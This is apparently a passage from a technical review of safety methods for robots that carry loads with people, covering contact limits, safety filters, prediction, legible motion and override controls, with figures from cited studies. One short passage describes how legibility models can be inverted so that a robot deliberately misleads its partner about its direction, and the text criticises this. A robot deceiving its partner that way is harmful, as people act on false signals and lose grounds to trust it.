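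Sharp objects require far lower speeds, so a handover robot's controller needs information about what the robot is holding. If an edge could press a hand against a table, Thumm and colleagues allow only 0.02 joules of kinetic energy, a limit taken from tests of skin damage. The empty arm in the example would then have to stay below 0.06 metres per second.

The formula itself has weaknesses. Half the moving mass can be a poor estimate of what a person feels, because an arm is harder to push in some directions and postures than in others. Zanella and colleagues explain that the estimate is often too cautious but can also permit too much energy. A more accurate value for a push in direction $\mathbf{u}$ is

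$$m_{\mathbf{u}} = \left(\mathbf{u}^{\top} J M^{-1} J^{\top} \mathbf{u}\right)^{-1}$$

where $M$ describes how the arm's mass resists movement at the joints and $J$ relates joint movement to movement at the point of contact. This needs an accurate model of the arm and its load, which is hard to obtain for an unfamiliar table. The underlying pain measurements also came from adults, so they say little about the child in the pillar example.

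A simpler rule in the final draft treats any contact as safe if the robot moves slower than 0.25 metres per second. Thumm and colleagues object that heavy robots can exceed the force limits at this speed and that sharp ones can cause injuries. The example supports their objection because, even without its wheeled base, the loaded arm would have to stay below 0.16 metres per second wherever it could clamp someone's chest.

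### Limiting force through a shared load

A robot can pull very hard on a shared load even while moving slowly, so a speed limit doesn't limit the pull. An engineer can limit it directly with separate software that the policy can't override, which makes the robot yield once the force measured at its wrist reaches a set value.

The pain limits are a poor guide to that value because they describe when pressure on a body part starts to hurt, whereas a pull transmitted through a table affects the partner's grip and balance. Someone with a firm grip might feel no pain at 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14 kg mass, and still stumble. The designer has to choose a limit for the particular load and partner, and test it.

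Another approach limits the energy that the controller can add to the robot's movement. The software tracks the remaining allowance as a virtual energy tank. The controller draws on the tank whenever it adds energy, and can't add any more once the tank is empty. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) applies this idea to the contact limits. According to Zanella and colleagues, another team showed that a reinforcement-learning policy can learn to complete its task within such an energy limit.

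Whether the tank protects anyone depends on its size. Zanella and colleagues warn that a very large tank can satisfy a mathematical proof of stability without ever restricting the robot in practice. A small tank can stop the robot halfway through the task. Raising a 20 kg table by one centimetre takes about 2 joules, which is more than the chest limit, so the software has to account for lifting separately. Even a limited amount of energy can cause a sudden jerk if the robot releases it too quickly, so some controllers also limit power.

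Stopping as soon as the robot detects contact mainly prevents it from continuing to squeeze the person. The stop comes too late for the first impact. Thumm and colleagues used a reaction that took up to 0.1 seconds, and the force of a collision can peak before that.

### Checking every step together with a way to stop

A safety filter is a separate program that checks each of the policy's actions and replaces any that would break a limit. SARA shield, a filter by Thumm and colleagues, extends a method from *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022). The filter lets the robot take a step only after it has found a safe way for the robot to stop afterwards.

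The shield turns the policy's action into a planned movement. At each control step, it takes the next small part of this movement and adds a complete stopping manoeuvre. It then uses reachability analysis to calculate everywhere that each part of the person's body could reach before the robot had stopped, and everywhere the robot would pass through. The robot takes the step if these two regions don't overlap, or if it would be moving slowly enough for a contact to be harmless. Otherwise, it carries out the stopping manoeuvre from the previous step, which the shield has already verified. A robot that starts from a safe standstill therefore always has a safe way to stop.

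The frequency of these checks matters because a policy commits the robot for much longer than one control step. In *Human-Robot Gym*, a set of simulated tasks for training collaborative robots, Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2024) point out that a learned action can last 0.2 seconds and that checking only once per action would make the robot very cautious. A person moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 32 centimetres in that time, and 1.28 metres during a 0.8-second chunk. On their real robot, the shield checked about 167 times per second, so a person at that speed could move only about one centimetre between checks.

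The shield rules out clamping where it can, so that it doesn't treat every contact as a possible clamping. A robot can't clamp a hand against a wall the hand can't reach in time, in a gap wider than the hand, or while moving away from the wall. In these cases, the shield applies the limits for free contacts, which are much higher for sharp shapes. Some of these limits come from tests on dew claws as a substitute for human skin, so they are less certain than the pain measurements.

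Thumm and colleagues tested the shield with recordings of six people who stacked blocks, solved a puzzle, drove in screws and assembled parts inside the robot's workspace. They simulated a robot that moved back and forth between two places on the table, and measured how far it got compared with a robot that had no protection. The table gives the results for a blunt gripper.

| Protection | Share of the movement completed |
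|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last possible moment before contact | 59.2% |
| Shield that treats every contact as a clamping | 82.3% |
| Full shield | 92.6% |

The robot stood still during the recordings, so the people had no moving robot to avoid or get used to. A test with a real, moving robot gave similar results, with 93.7% for the full shield and 55.9% for stopping before contact. In separate collision tests with a force-measuring device, no measurement exceeded the limits. These experiments show that a formal guarantee need not slow a robot much, but the robot followed a fixed path, so they do not show how much the guarantee would reduce a learned policy's performance.

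The guarantee holds only under certain conditions:

- The sensors must always locate the person, with a known maximum error and delay. The researchers used a motion-tracking system, which few workplaces have.
- No part of the person's body may approach faster than 1.6 metres per second. A quick reach or a run can exceed this.
- The robot must follow its planned movement within a known error.
- The software needs a model of everything against which the robot could clamp someone.
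- The person must not move into a harmful contact. The shield allows for the person's speed when it calculates where they could be, but not when it calculates how hard they would hit the robot.

The last condition is hard to avoid, since even a motionless robot can't protect someone who runs into it. The others are a bigger problem when a robot and a person carry a table together. The table hides part of the person's body from the cameras, extends the robot's shape and moves with both carriers, so the shield would need an accurate model of it. A partner who pulls hard on the table may also drag the arm off its planned path by more than the allowed error.

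The choice of contact limit strongly affects how useful a robot is, as in handovers. In Human-Robot Gym, an earlier version of the shield slows the robot to 5 millimetres per second before any contact. At that speed, the last five centimetres of a handover would take ten seconds. Energy limits that depend on the body part and type of contact let the robot move at a much more natural pace.

### Keeping the filter from confusing the policy

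A filter can protect the person and still make the robot fail at its task. Control barrier functions, a popular kind of filter, illustrate the problem. The engineer defines a quantity $h$ that is positive when the situation is safe, such as the distance to the person minus a minimum of 0.5 metres. At each moment, the filter finds the command closest to the policy's command $u_\pi$ that does not let $h$ shrink too fast:

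$$\min_u \lVert u - u_\pi \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ sets how cautious the filter is. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, a robot 0.7 metres from a person may close the gap at no more than 0.4 metres per second, and at 0.6 metres the limit falls to 0.2 metres per second. At 0.5 metres, the robot may not come any closer, and it has to retreat if the person keeps approaching. The guarantee depends on knowing the person's position and movement, and on the robot being able to carry out the corrected commands.

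The correction often pushes the robot sideways or backwards, to positions that the demonstrations don't include. A diffusion policy may then behave erratically because it was not trained to continue from there. *PC-Diffuser* (2026), on diffusion planners for driving, similarly objects that a filter correcting one step at a time can fail to account for the rest of the plan.

Römer and colleagues avoid this by braking along the policy's path. Their filter, PACS, turns each action chunk into a smooth path and adjusts only how fast the robot moves along it. It uses reachability analysis up to 1,000 times per second to check that the robot can still stop on this path before a contact, or be slow enough for the contact to be harmless. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the robot does not give the policy unfamiliar inputs.

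In the real tasks, the policies succeeded in 80% of runs with the filter and 79% without it, and the rates differed by at most three percentage points in any task. The robot broke no safety limits with the filter on. In the sorting task, PACS succeeded in 80% of 30 runs, while a control barrier function succeeded in 43%. The barrier function often pushed the arm away from the person, and the policy then had trouble recovering.

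The simulated results show a drawback that comparing "filter on" with "filter off" does not reveal. The average success rates across three tasks with a moving obstacle were as follows.

| Control method | Success |
|---|---|
| Original controller, no protection | 91% |
| PACS controller, filter switched off | 70% |
| PACS, stopping before contact | 69% |
| PACS, limiting contact energy | 72% |
| Control barrier function | 4% |

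Braking barely reduced the success rate, but the rate had already fallen by 21 percentage points before the filter did anything. Römer and colleagues attribute this mainly to small errors in converting the policy's gripper-position commands into joint movements. In the hardest task, success fell from 74% to 34%. The real robot's policy output joint movements directly, which may be why no such loss appeared there. An engineer should therefore compare the complete protected system with the original policy, as well as comparing results with the filter on and off.

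Sorting also took longer with a person nearby, averaging 32.6 seconds compared with 21.7 seconds when the robot worked alone with PACS. The blocks always started in the same places when the robot worked alone, so the filter does not account for the whole difference. When nobody was near, turning chunks into smooth paths cut the time from 25.2 to 21.7 seconds.

If the partner stands in the way at the pillar and waits, the robot stops and waits too, because the filter can only brake along the path and can't choose another. The policy has to find one, and Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to later work. A sudden stop can also be dangerous. *PC-Diffuser* makes this point about emergency braking in traffic, and the same may be true when a person and the robot carry a heavy load together.

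Other methods build the safety limit into the process that generates the actions, pushing the sequence of actions towards a safe region at each refinement step. Some of these methods guarantee only that the sequence stays safe from one refinement step to the next, not that the robot's actual movement will be safe. *PC-Diffuser* addresses this by applying the limit to the executed movement.

### Using predictions to be less cautious

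A worst-case limit makes the robot slow down to guard against movements that people rarely make. Prediction could reduce this slowdown if the robot were able to detect when its predictions are unreliable.

Jaime Fisac and his co-workers developed confidence-aware prediction for this purpose in 2018. Their model assumes that a person is more likely to choose an action $a$ the better it serves their presumed goal:

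$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, Q(s,a)}$$

$Q$ measures how well the action serves the goal in situation $s$, and $\beta$ expresses how closely the person follows the model. A high $\beta$ makes the best action almost certain, while $\beta = 0$ makes every action equally likely. The robot updates its estimate of $\beta$ as it watches the person, so its predictions spread out when the person behaves unexpectedly.

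Suppose going left round the pillar scores one point more than going right, and the robot considers $\beta = 3$ and $\beta = 0$ equally likely. It predicts a 73% chance that the partner will go left. If the partner then steps right, the probability of $\beta = 3$ falls from 50% to 9%, because a step right is very unlikely when $\beta = 3$. The chance that the next step will be to the left falls to 54%, so the robot has to prepare for both directions.

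This is better than the false confidence of a model that must always choose between its known options. But the robot loses confidence only after the person has done something unexpected, and that first movement may cause the collision. The model also can't predict an action it doesn't contain, such as putting the table down, whatever the value of $\beta$.

Conformal prediction uses past errors instead of a model of how people choose. An engineer records how far each of $n$ earlier predictions was from where the person actually went, then sorts these errors by size. To get a bound that a new error will exceed at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the time, the engineer takes the error at position

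$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

in the sorted list, rounding up. With 99 recorded errors and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, this is the 95th smallest. The method works for any predictor, even a poor one, because a poor predictor simply gets a wide bound.

Suppose the bound is 0.25 metres and the policy predicts that the partner will approach at 0.5 metres per second. In the protective-distance example, the partner would cover 0.20 metres before the robot stopped. Adding the bound raises this to 0.45 metres and makes the total distance 0.90 metres instead of 1.09. But a robot that predicts every 0.8 seconds makes 4,500 predictions an hour, and the error could exceed the bound in about 225 of them. Most of these errors would not lead to a collision, since the partner may be far away or moving in another direction, but there are still too many to rely on the bound alone. Setting a bound that fails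 once in a million predictions would require at least 999,999 recorded errors.

The calculation is valid only if every ordering of the recorded and new cases is equally likely. A person who reacts to the robot can break this condition. If the engineer recorded the errors while the robot kept 1.09 metres away, hardly anyone may have flinched. Once the robot uses the new bound and comes within 0.90 metres, more people may flinch, and the policy predicts flinches badly. If 12% of people flinch at the shorter distance and each flinch causes a prediction error larger than the bound, the error rate is at least 12% instead of the promised 5%.

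Recording new errors at the shorter distance would correct the bound, but the robot would then keep a different distance, and people might react differently again. Some versions widen the bound after each miss. This can bring the average error rate back to its target over time, but it doesn't prevent the misses that trigger the widening.

An average error rate, like an average success rate, can hide differences between people. A 5% error rate could mean that the bound always holds for 19 out of 20 workers and always fails for the other one. Engineers should check the errors separately for each person and each version of the policy.

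Predictions are safest when they can only make the robot more cautious. If the policy predicts that the partner will reach across the table, the robot could slow down early, while the shield still guards against any movement by the partner at up to 1.6 metres per second. The robot then slows gradually instead of stopping suddenly, and a wrong prediction only delays it a little.

### Choosing tasks that need fewer interventions

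A robot can also recover lost time without changing any limit by using prediction to decide what to do next. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheduler that learns where and when the safety system slows the robot down.

The robot first does its tasks in random order while the software records the positions of the robot and the person, where each is heading, and how much the safety system slows the robot. A neural network learns to predict the average slowdown over the next few seconds. The robot then chooses the available task with the smallest predicted slowdown. A second version looks several tasks ahead by simulating many random sequences.

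For example, the robot might have to fetch one part near the partner's hands and another from the other side of the table, each of which takes five seconds at full speed. If it expects to move at 40% of full speed for the first part and 90% for the second, they would take 12.5 and 5.6 seconds. It would fetch the second part now and the first one later, when the partner may have moved away.

The scheduler does not need access to the safety system's rules, which manufacturers often hide. One team can therefore design the safety system while another improves efficiency. Faroni and colleagues report significantly shorter cycle times in experiments where a robot and a person picked and packed boxes.

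Their model assumes that the person's movements don't depend on what the robot does. The same assumption can invalidate a conformal bound, but an error matters much less here because the safety system still protects the partner. If the partner reacts to the robot unexpectedly, the robot may choose a slow task. The method also requires knowing what the partner is working on, and it only helps when the robot has a choice of tasks. It would suit the radio assembly, where the robot could fetch some parts in a different order, but it would help little at the pillar, where the robot and its partner have only one task and must do it together.

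## Making the robot's next move predictable to the partner

Limits on distance and force reduce the harm when a robot and its partner choose opposite sides of the pillar. The partner can often avoid the mismatch if they know early enough which side the robot will take.

A robot's motion is predictable if a partner who knows its goal can tell how it will get there, and legible if a partner who doesn't know the goal can work it out early from the motion. If the two are carrying a table past a pillar and have agreed to pass on the left, predictability matters more, because the partner expects the table to head straight for the gap and a wide swing would surprise them. If they haven't agreed on a side, swinging left early helps the partner see which gap the robot is heading for. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, defined both properties mathematically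 and found in experiments that they can conflict.

### Scoring a path

The legibility score is the probability that an observer gives to the robot's true goal, averaged over the motion:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G_R \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

Here $\xi$ is the path, $S$ is its start, $G_R$ is the true goal, and $\xi_{S\to\xi(t)}$ is the part of the path the observer has seen by time $t$. The weight $f(t)$ is largest at the start, when the observer knows least.

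The score also needs a model of how the observer guesses. The usual one assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently:

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto P(G)\, \frac{e^{-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)}}{e^{-V_G(S)}}$$

$C$ is the cost of the path so far, and $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest cost of getting from the robot's current position $Q$ to the goal $G$. A goal seems likely if the path so far would be an efficient way to reach it.

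Suppose the pillar is three metres ahead and the two gaps are one metre to its left and right. The robot's goal is the left gap, the partner has no expectation either way, and each metre of travel adds a penalty of 2. One path leads straight to the left gap. The other goes diagonally, one metre forward and one metre left, then straight ahead.

| Share of the path covered | Weight | Probability of "left", direct path | Probability of "left", exaggerated path |
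|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 60% | 71% |
| 50% | 2 | 75% | 86% |
| 75% | 1 | 90% | 93% |
| Legibility score | | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The exaggerated path is only 8% longer. A partner who commits once they are 70% sure could commit with 2.4 metres left to the pillar, compared with 1.7 metres on the direct path. But the exaggerated path is less predictable. Under the same model, a partner who already knew the robot was going left would consider it only 60% as likely as the direct path.

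The score does not account for the length of the path, so a planner that maximised it alone would swing the table wider and wider. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far the motion could depart from what people expect. Exaggeration within that limit helped novice users recognise the goal, but going beyond it made them less confident about what the robot intended.

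### Whether legible motion helps people work

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested three kinds of motion with 18 people who prepared tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Functional motion only had to reach the cup without a collision, predictable motion took an efficient path, and legible motion exaggerated that path. All three motions took the same time.

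When the cups stood close together, participants recognised the goal 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. Seventeen of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion, and 12 preferred the legible robot overall. When the cups were far apart, the two motions worked equally well, because even a direct reach made the goal clear early.

The time saved did not clearly shorten the whole task. Fifteen people finished sooner with legible motion, but the average difference was not significant. Some had guessed correctly but then looked back at the robot to check, and lost some of the time they had gained. Participants felt equally safe with both kinds of motion.

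Functional motion did much worse on both time measures and on the ratings. Its planner builds paths from random samples, and the researchers chose the least legible path from a small set, so the result shows how bad such motion can be rather than how bad it usually is. Several participants read intentions into the random movements. One thought the robot was searching for a cup, and another felt "tricked".

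The robot's cups and their order were fixed in advance, so it never had to react to the person. At the pillar, the robot may change its goal because of what the partner does, which makes its motion harder to read.

### Why a learned policy is harder to read

A robot whose policy samples its actions can move differently each time it faces the same situation. Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, trained a diffusion policy on two tasks. The 200 simulated paths for each task ranged from almost straight to strongly curved, and the policy reproduced the whole range. A partner who has watched such a robot ten times still can't tell which kind of path it will take next.

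One method leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds two small networks to steer it. The first was trained on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the second on the most efficient fifth. A geometric rule selects the first network only when another possible goal lies close to the robot's route, and the second otherwise.

In ambiguous navigation scenes, this raised the score for how clearly the robot avoided the wrong goal from 0.42 to 0.64, but lowered the efficiency score from 0.77 to 0.47. In clear scenes, efficiency rose from 0.61 to 0.85. The scores are relative to the range in the training data. They measure only the geometry of the paths, and nobody has yet tested whether people find these paths easier to interpret. Computing a path took about five seconds on the real robot, which is too slow when a table is already moving towards a pillar.

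The robot's goal must be set before this method can generate motion that expresses it. A joint policy may choose a side only as it generates each chunk, so there is no fixed choice for the motion to express. A builder could have the system choose a side first and then generate movements that lead there.

Small changes in the camera images can also make the robot switch plans. Suppose the estimated probability that the pair should pass on the left varies between 48% and 52%. A robot that always takes the more likely side would reverse every time the estimate crossed 50%, for no reason the partner could see. The robot could instead keep its side until the probability for the other side reached 70%. It would then respond more slowly when the partner had changed their mind, so a clear push from the partner should override the threshold.

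Updates are a third source of surprise, because they can change habits that a regular partner has come to rely on.

Adaptation nevertheless has benefits. Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, found that teams worked more fluently and people were more satisfied when the robot adapted its motion to them. In the joystick study by Nikolaidis and colleagues, people trusted an adapting robot more than an unyielding one. In the study by Al-Saadi and colleagues, people applied less force to a shared box when the robot gave up its own target after detecting a conflict.

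These studies measured fluency, satisfaction, trust and effort, while the tea study measured how soon people recognised a goal. Someone working near a robot may benefit when it keeps out of the way, even if they don't know what it will do next. In the tea task, people could not start until they knew this. Carrying a table requires the robot both to keep out of its partner's way and to be predictable, so it should be free to change sides but should make each change obvious early.

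### Showing a side through the load

The stick study by Yang and Mavrogiannis is the best test of this idea in carrying tasks. Their signalling controller went left and right about equally often, so people could not have learned to expect one side, yet it succeeded in 71 of its 72 trials.

The controller compares 100 candidate movements 15 times a second, each covering the next 3.75 seconds. It scores each one on progress towards the goal, distance from the obstacle and how uncertain the person would still be about the side. The robot carries out the first step of the resulting plan and then plans again. The plain planner was identical except that it gave uncertainty no weight, so comparing the two shows the effect of signalling.

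The model of the person's uncertainty explains why the robot took wide paths. The model measures how far the stick has turned round the obstacle. Based on the stick's position alone, the side it has turned towards has a probability of 70% after 36 degrees and 100% after 90 degrees. Moving sideways early is the quickest way to increase this angle.

| Average result | Signalling planner | Plain planner | Learned prediction |
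|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, out of 7 | 5.73 | 4.64 | 3.67 |
| Competence, out of 9 | 6.06 | 5.15 | 4.02 |
| Discomfort, out of 9 | 2.15 | 2.86 | 3.22 |
| Time in successful trials | 28.5 s | 28.9 s | 25.0 s |

Participants rated the signalling robot significantly better than the other two robots on fluency, competence and discomfort. They described the robot that tracked a learned prediction as "unpredictable" and "indecisive". That robot's shorter time covers only its 37 successful trials, which may have been the ones where the pair happened to agree from the start.

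The ratings are weaker evidence than the success rates. Before each questionnaire, the experimenters told participants how often they had succeeded with that robot, which may have influenced their answers. The participants were also 18 to 29 years old and unusually familiar with robots.

The controller reduced its own estimate of people's uncertainty about which side the robot would take. The higher success rate suggests that the estimate was useful, but the estimate is not a measurement of what people knew. The study did not ask them when they knew which side the robot would take.

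In one of the three starting positions, the participant stood in front of the robot, faced the goal and held the stick behind their back. They could probably feel the robot's signal better than they could see it. The reported averages combine all three positions, so they don't show whether the signal worked as well by touch as by sight. This matters when carrying a table, because the person in front may have their back to the robot.

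### Getting the partner to show theirs

A robot can also act so that the partner reveals what they want. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, developed a planner that steers people towards critical decision points, which are situations where people with different goals would do different things next. It rates each situation by

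$$M = \sum_{i<j} D(p_i, p_j)$$

where $p_i$ is the set of probabilities for the person's next action if they have goal $i$, given what has happened so far, and $D$ measures how much two such sets differ.

Far from the pillar, a partner who wants to go left might step left 55% of the time, and one who wants to go right might step left 45% of the time. The difference is only 0.10, so the robot learns little from the next step about which side the partner wants. Closer to the pillar, the figures might be 95% and 5%, a difference of 0.90. The robot could slow down and hold the table straight there, if there is still room to turn either way, and use the partner's next push to decide which side to take.

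Ghose and colleagues tested the planner on the kitchen task from their study of changing goals. If the dish could be either a salad or a stew, the robot would fetch another ingredient that both needed instead of filling the bowl or the pan. The person then had to put the kale into one or the other, which revealed the dish. The planner looks four actions ahead and balances what it would learn against how useful each action is for the dishes still possible.

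In simulation, a dish took 18.7 steps on average if nobody wasted any. The planner added 0.70 steps, while three other methods added between 7.02 and 11.0. The planner usually predicted the dish correctly in the first third of the task, and its last wrong prediction came around the middle. A version that chose only generally useful actions also predicted dishes well but wasted many more steps because it avoided actions that were more specific.

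Ghose and colleagues have not yet tested the method with recruited participants. One of the researchers did the cooking in both demonstrations with a real robot. Those runs took one and three extra steps, compared with seven to ten for the other methods. The simulated cooks made no mistakes, never changed their minds and could not wait. A real cook might wait for the robot to commit first, which would leave both stuck on general preparations.

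The same planner also worked when the robot's goal conflicted with the person's. In a game of hide-and-seek, the robot first showed itself so that the hider would flee towards a decision point. It then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went. In real-world trials with a researcher steering the hider, the robot took 27 time steps on average to catch it, while two simpler strategies took 24 and 39 steps longer.

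### When influence becomes steering

A robot's influence on its partner is easiest to justify when it leads the partner to reveal a choice that is still theirs to make. In the kitchen, the robot's actions affect when the cook shows which dish they are making, but not which dish they make. The cook also benefits directly, because the robot stops fetching the wrong ingredients.

Signalling a side through a shared load is more ambiguous, because the motion that shows the robot's choice also pulls the partner towards it. In the earlier example, the exaggerated path has moved the table 60 centimetres to the left after a quarter of the distance. A partner who wants the right-hand gap must then move it 1.6 metres to the right, compared with 1.25 metres on the direct path. The exaggerated path helps the partner understand the robot sooner, but makes it more work to choose the other gap.

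The stick controller had no term for what the partner wanted. Its objective rewarded persuading an unwilling partner as much as agreeing with a willing one, since both reduce uncertainty. A high success rate could result from either. To tell these cases apart, experimenters could ask people privately before each trial which side they prefer, then record how often the pair takes the other side and who moves sideways first.

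An early signal from the robot saves time when the partner has no preference. But if the partner might know something the robot doesn't, such as that a child is playing on the right, the robot should let them choose while it is still easy to change course. The robot often can't tell which case applies, so it should make its first signal small and drop it if the partner resists.

A robot can also use a model of how people guess goals to mislead them. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the mathematics of legibility to deception. A robot carrying an object with a partner could start to the left so that the partner relaxes their grip on the right, then swing right. Even if this made the carrying faster, the partner would have acted on a false signal and would have good reason to distrust later ones.

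People also need to know that the robot influences them. Experimenters often explain the robot's method only afterwards to avoid biasing the results, as Yang and Mavrogiannis did, but this reason does not apply in a workplace. A partner who has been told "it will lean towards one side early, and you can push it back" can treat the lean as a proposal. Without that explanation, they may think the robot has detected an obstacle ahead that they have not, and give in.

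### What the designer can choose

The simplest way to make the robot predictable is a fixed convention, such as always passing on the left unless the partner pushes right. In the observer model, a convention changes the starting probability $P(G)$. If the partner begins 90% sure of left, a direct path raises this to 93% after a quarter of the distance. Without a convention, the partner would be only 60% sure at that point. The convention makes the robot's move easier to predict than exaggerating its path does.

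Once the robot has a convention, exceptions to it are harder to signal. If the robot takes a direct path to the right, the partner gives "right" a probability of only 14% after a quarter of the distance and 25% at the halfway point. Even with the exaggerated path, the probability is only 41% at halfway. A robot that has to break its own convention should stop or use an explicit signal, because its motion alone may reveal its direction too late.

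Reducing the variety of samples is a less rigid option. The engineer can sample several action chunks and keep the one closest to the previous plan, or train only on demonstrations that follow the convention. Starting from the same random noise each time is not fully reliable, because camera images always differ slightly and a small difference can still change which side the robot chooses. Removing every demonstration of going right would make the robot consistent, but it might then be unable to go right when the left is blocked.

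Lights and projected paths can show the robot's choice before it moves, without pulling on the load. They must show a plan that the robot will keep, because an arrow that points left while the policy samples a path to the right is worse for the partner than no arrow. A 1.6-second chunk covers only 48 centimetres at 0.3 metres per second, so projecting it would reveal little about how the robot will pass a pillar three metres away. The display should instead show which side the robot has chosen, and the robot should keep to that side until it announces a change.

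When a robot and a person carry a table together, the table can hide a path projected on the floor, and a person walking backwards can't see the floor behind them. A light on the robot's end of the table, or a short vibration in the partner's handle, may work better. Someone who walks in front with their back to the robot needs a signal they can hear or feel.

When designers update the robot's policy, they should tell partners how its behaviour will change. A partner can predict the robot's moves from "the robot now passes on the right when that side is wider", but not from "version 4.2 improves navigation". Updates should not take effect in the middle of a job, and regular partners need a few runs with a light load afterwards. If the robot keeps learning from every run, it is almost impossible to announce changes this way, so it is better to collect them and release them together.

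### Measuring what people can guess

To measure legibility, an experimenter can stop the robot at random distances from the pillar and ask the partner which side it will take and how sure they are. An experimenter can also have people call out the goal as soon as they know it, as in the tea study. People should carry the load during either test, since a video leaves out what they would feel through their hands.

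Experimenters should report the share of people who correctly guess the robot's next move at each distance, because an average across distances can hide guesses that come too late to use. If the pair needs 1.5 metres to change sides, a correct guess at one metre doesn't help. Experimenters should count confident wrong guesses separately, because a confident partner walks the wrong way instead of slowing down as an unsure one would. To be 95% sure that fewer than one guess in 20 is wrong at a given distance, an experimenter needs about 60 correct guesses in a row, ideally from 60 different people.

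Predictability needs a different test, in which people are told the goal and draw the path they expect before the robot moves. Asking people afterwards how predictable the motion was is unreliable. In the tea study, people tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable too, apparently because it had made their work easier. When the researchers asked 16 other people to imagine the motion before watching videos of it, about 70% of the choices favoured the direct path.

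An engineer can check consistency without any participants by running the same scene many times. If the robot goes left with probability $p$, two runs agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This is 82% for a robot that goes left nine times out of ten and 50% for one that chooses evenly. Even an experienced partner cannot predict the second robot's choice better than chance before the robot starts to move, so predicting it depends on how clearly and how early the robot shows its choice.

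## Keeping the partner able to lead, override and stop the robot

Knowing early which way the robot will go is of little use to a partner who can't change its direction. In the example with the child, the partner needs a way to send the robot left, or at least to stop it.

Continuous control changes the robot's movement as it happens, for example when the partner pushes the robot off its course. Discrete control changes the plan, such as which side of a pillar to pass or who leads. Emergency control stops the robot. For each type, a designer has to decide who has it, how fast it takes effect and whether someone carrying a table can use it.

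| Control | Who usually holds it | How soon it acts | With both hands on the load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | The partner | Within about half a second | Works, because the push travels through the load |
| Discrete | The partner, or software that interprets the partner's pushes | From a fraction of a second to several seconds | Works by push, voice or thumb button, but not by joystick or touchscreen |
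| Emergency | Often a supervisor | After the supervisor's reaction time, plus braking | A button on the robot or the wall is out of reach |

### A learned plan that yields to a push

PROACT, the carrying system by Yang and Mavrogiannis, gives the partner continuous control over a robot that has its own plan. Its neural network takes in the object's position and velocity over the last three seconds and the nearby part of a route from a separate planner. The route specifies a path across the floor but no speeds or times. The network predicts the object's motion over the next second, 20 times per second, and the robot uses only the first step of each prediction.

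An admittance controller then turns the partner's push into an extra velocity $v$:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \frac{F_t - D\,v_t}{M}\,\Delta t$$

$F_t$ is the force at the robot's wrist after the software filters out noise, $M$ is a virtual mass of 2 kg, and $D$ is a virtual damping of 25 newton-seconds per metre. The robot adds $v$ to the predicted velocity. When nobody pushes, $v$ fades to zero and the robot follows the prediction.

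Finally, a whole-body controller converts this target into wheel and joint speeds 500 times per second. It limits the base to 0.8 metres per second and scales a faster target down without changing its direction. Near an obstacle, it lets the base approach at no more than half the remaining clearance per second, so at 40 centimetres the limit is 0.2 metres per second. The partner therefore can't push the base into the pillar, but this rule covers only the base, so the load can still hit the pillar or press someone against it.

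Six people each carried a 3.75 kg storage container with the robot through a small course with several turns. Each person did six trials with each of three controllers, without knowing which one was running. All three used the same admittance and whole-body control and differed only in the plan. The robot followed a plan from the learned network, followed one from a hand-designed planner, or stood still until pushed. The table gives averages, with the time and physical measures taken from successful trials.

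| Result | No plan | Hand-designed plan | PROACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 36 of 36 | 35 of 36 | 35 of 36 |
| Time | 20.1 s | 18.8 s | 17.5 s |
| Force at the robot's wrist | 13.4 N | 9.3 N | 8.2 N |
| Interaction work | 115.4 J | 59.2 J | 47.1 J |
| Acceleration of the object | 0.50 m/s² | 0.84 m/s² | 0.84 m/s² |

Having a plan clearly saved effort. The robot without one tended to get stuck in corners, and people had to manoeuvre it out. The benefit of learning the plan is less certain, because the 12-joule gap between the two planning robots is smaller than the typical spread between people.

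The planning robots also accelerated the object about two-thirds more. Yang and Mavrogiannis suggest that part of this comes from taking the turns faster and part from an unwanted oscillation. The robot held the container with soft suction cups, which can produce false force readings. The filter delays those readings, so the admittance controller may push back at the wrong moment and make the container sway. The planning controllers take the object's recent motion as input, so they may then continue the swaying. In both failed trials, the container oscillated like this before the suction grip broke.

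One failure in 36 trials is compatible with a true failure rate from below 1% to about 14%, so the trials can't show that planning made grip failures more likely. But they show that a robot's predictions and compliance can amplify each other and cause a failure, even if each works well alone. Engineers should test the two together, using the real gripper and a load that wobbles.

The low forces do not show that people could overrule the robot. Everyone knew the goal and the route was the same in every trial, so the partner had little reason to move differently from the robot.

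### How hard the partner has to push

The published settings make it possible to estimate what an override would take. Under a steady push, $v$ stops changing once $F = Dv$. To cancel a planned speed of 0.5 metres per second, the admittance controller therefore needs

$$F = 25 \times 0.5 = 12.5 \text{ N}$$

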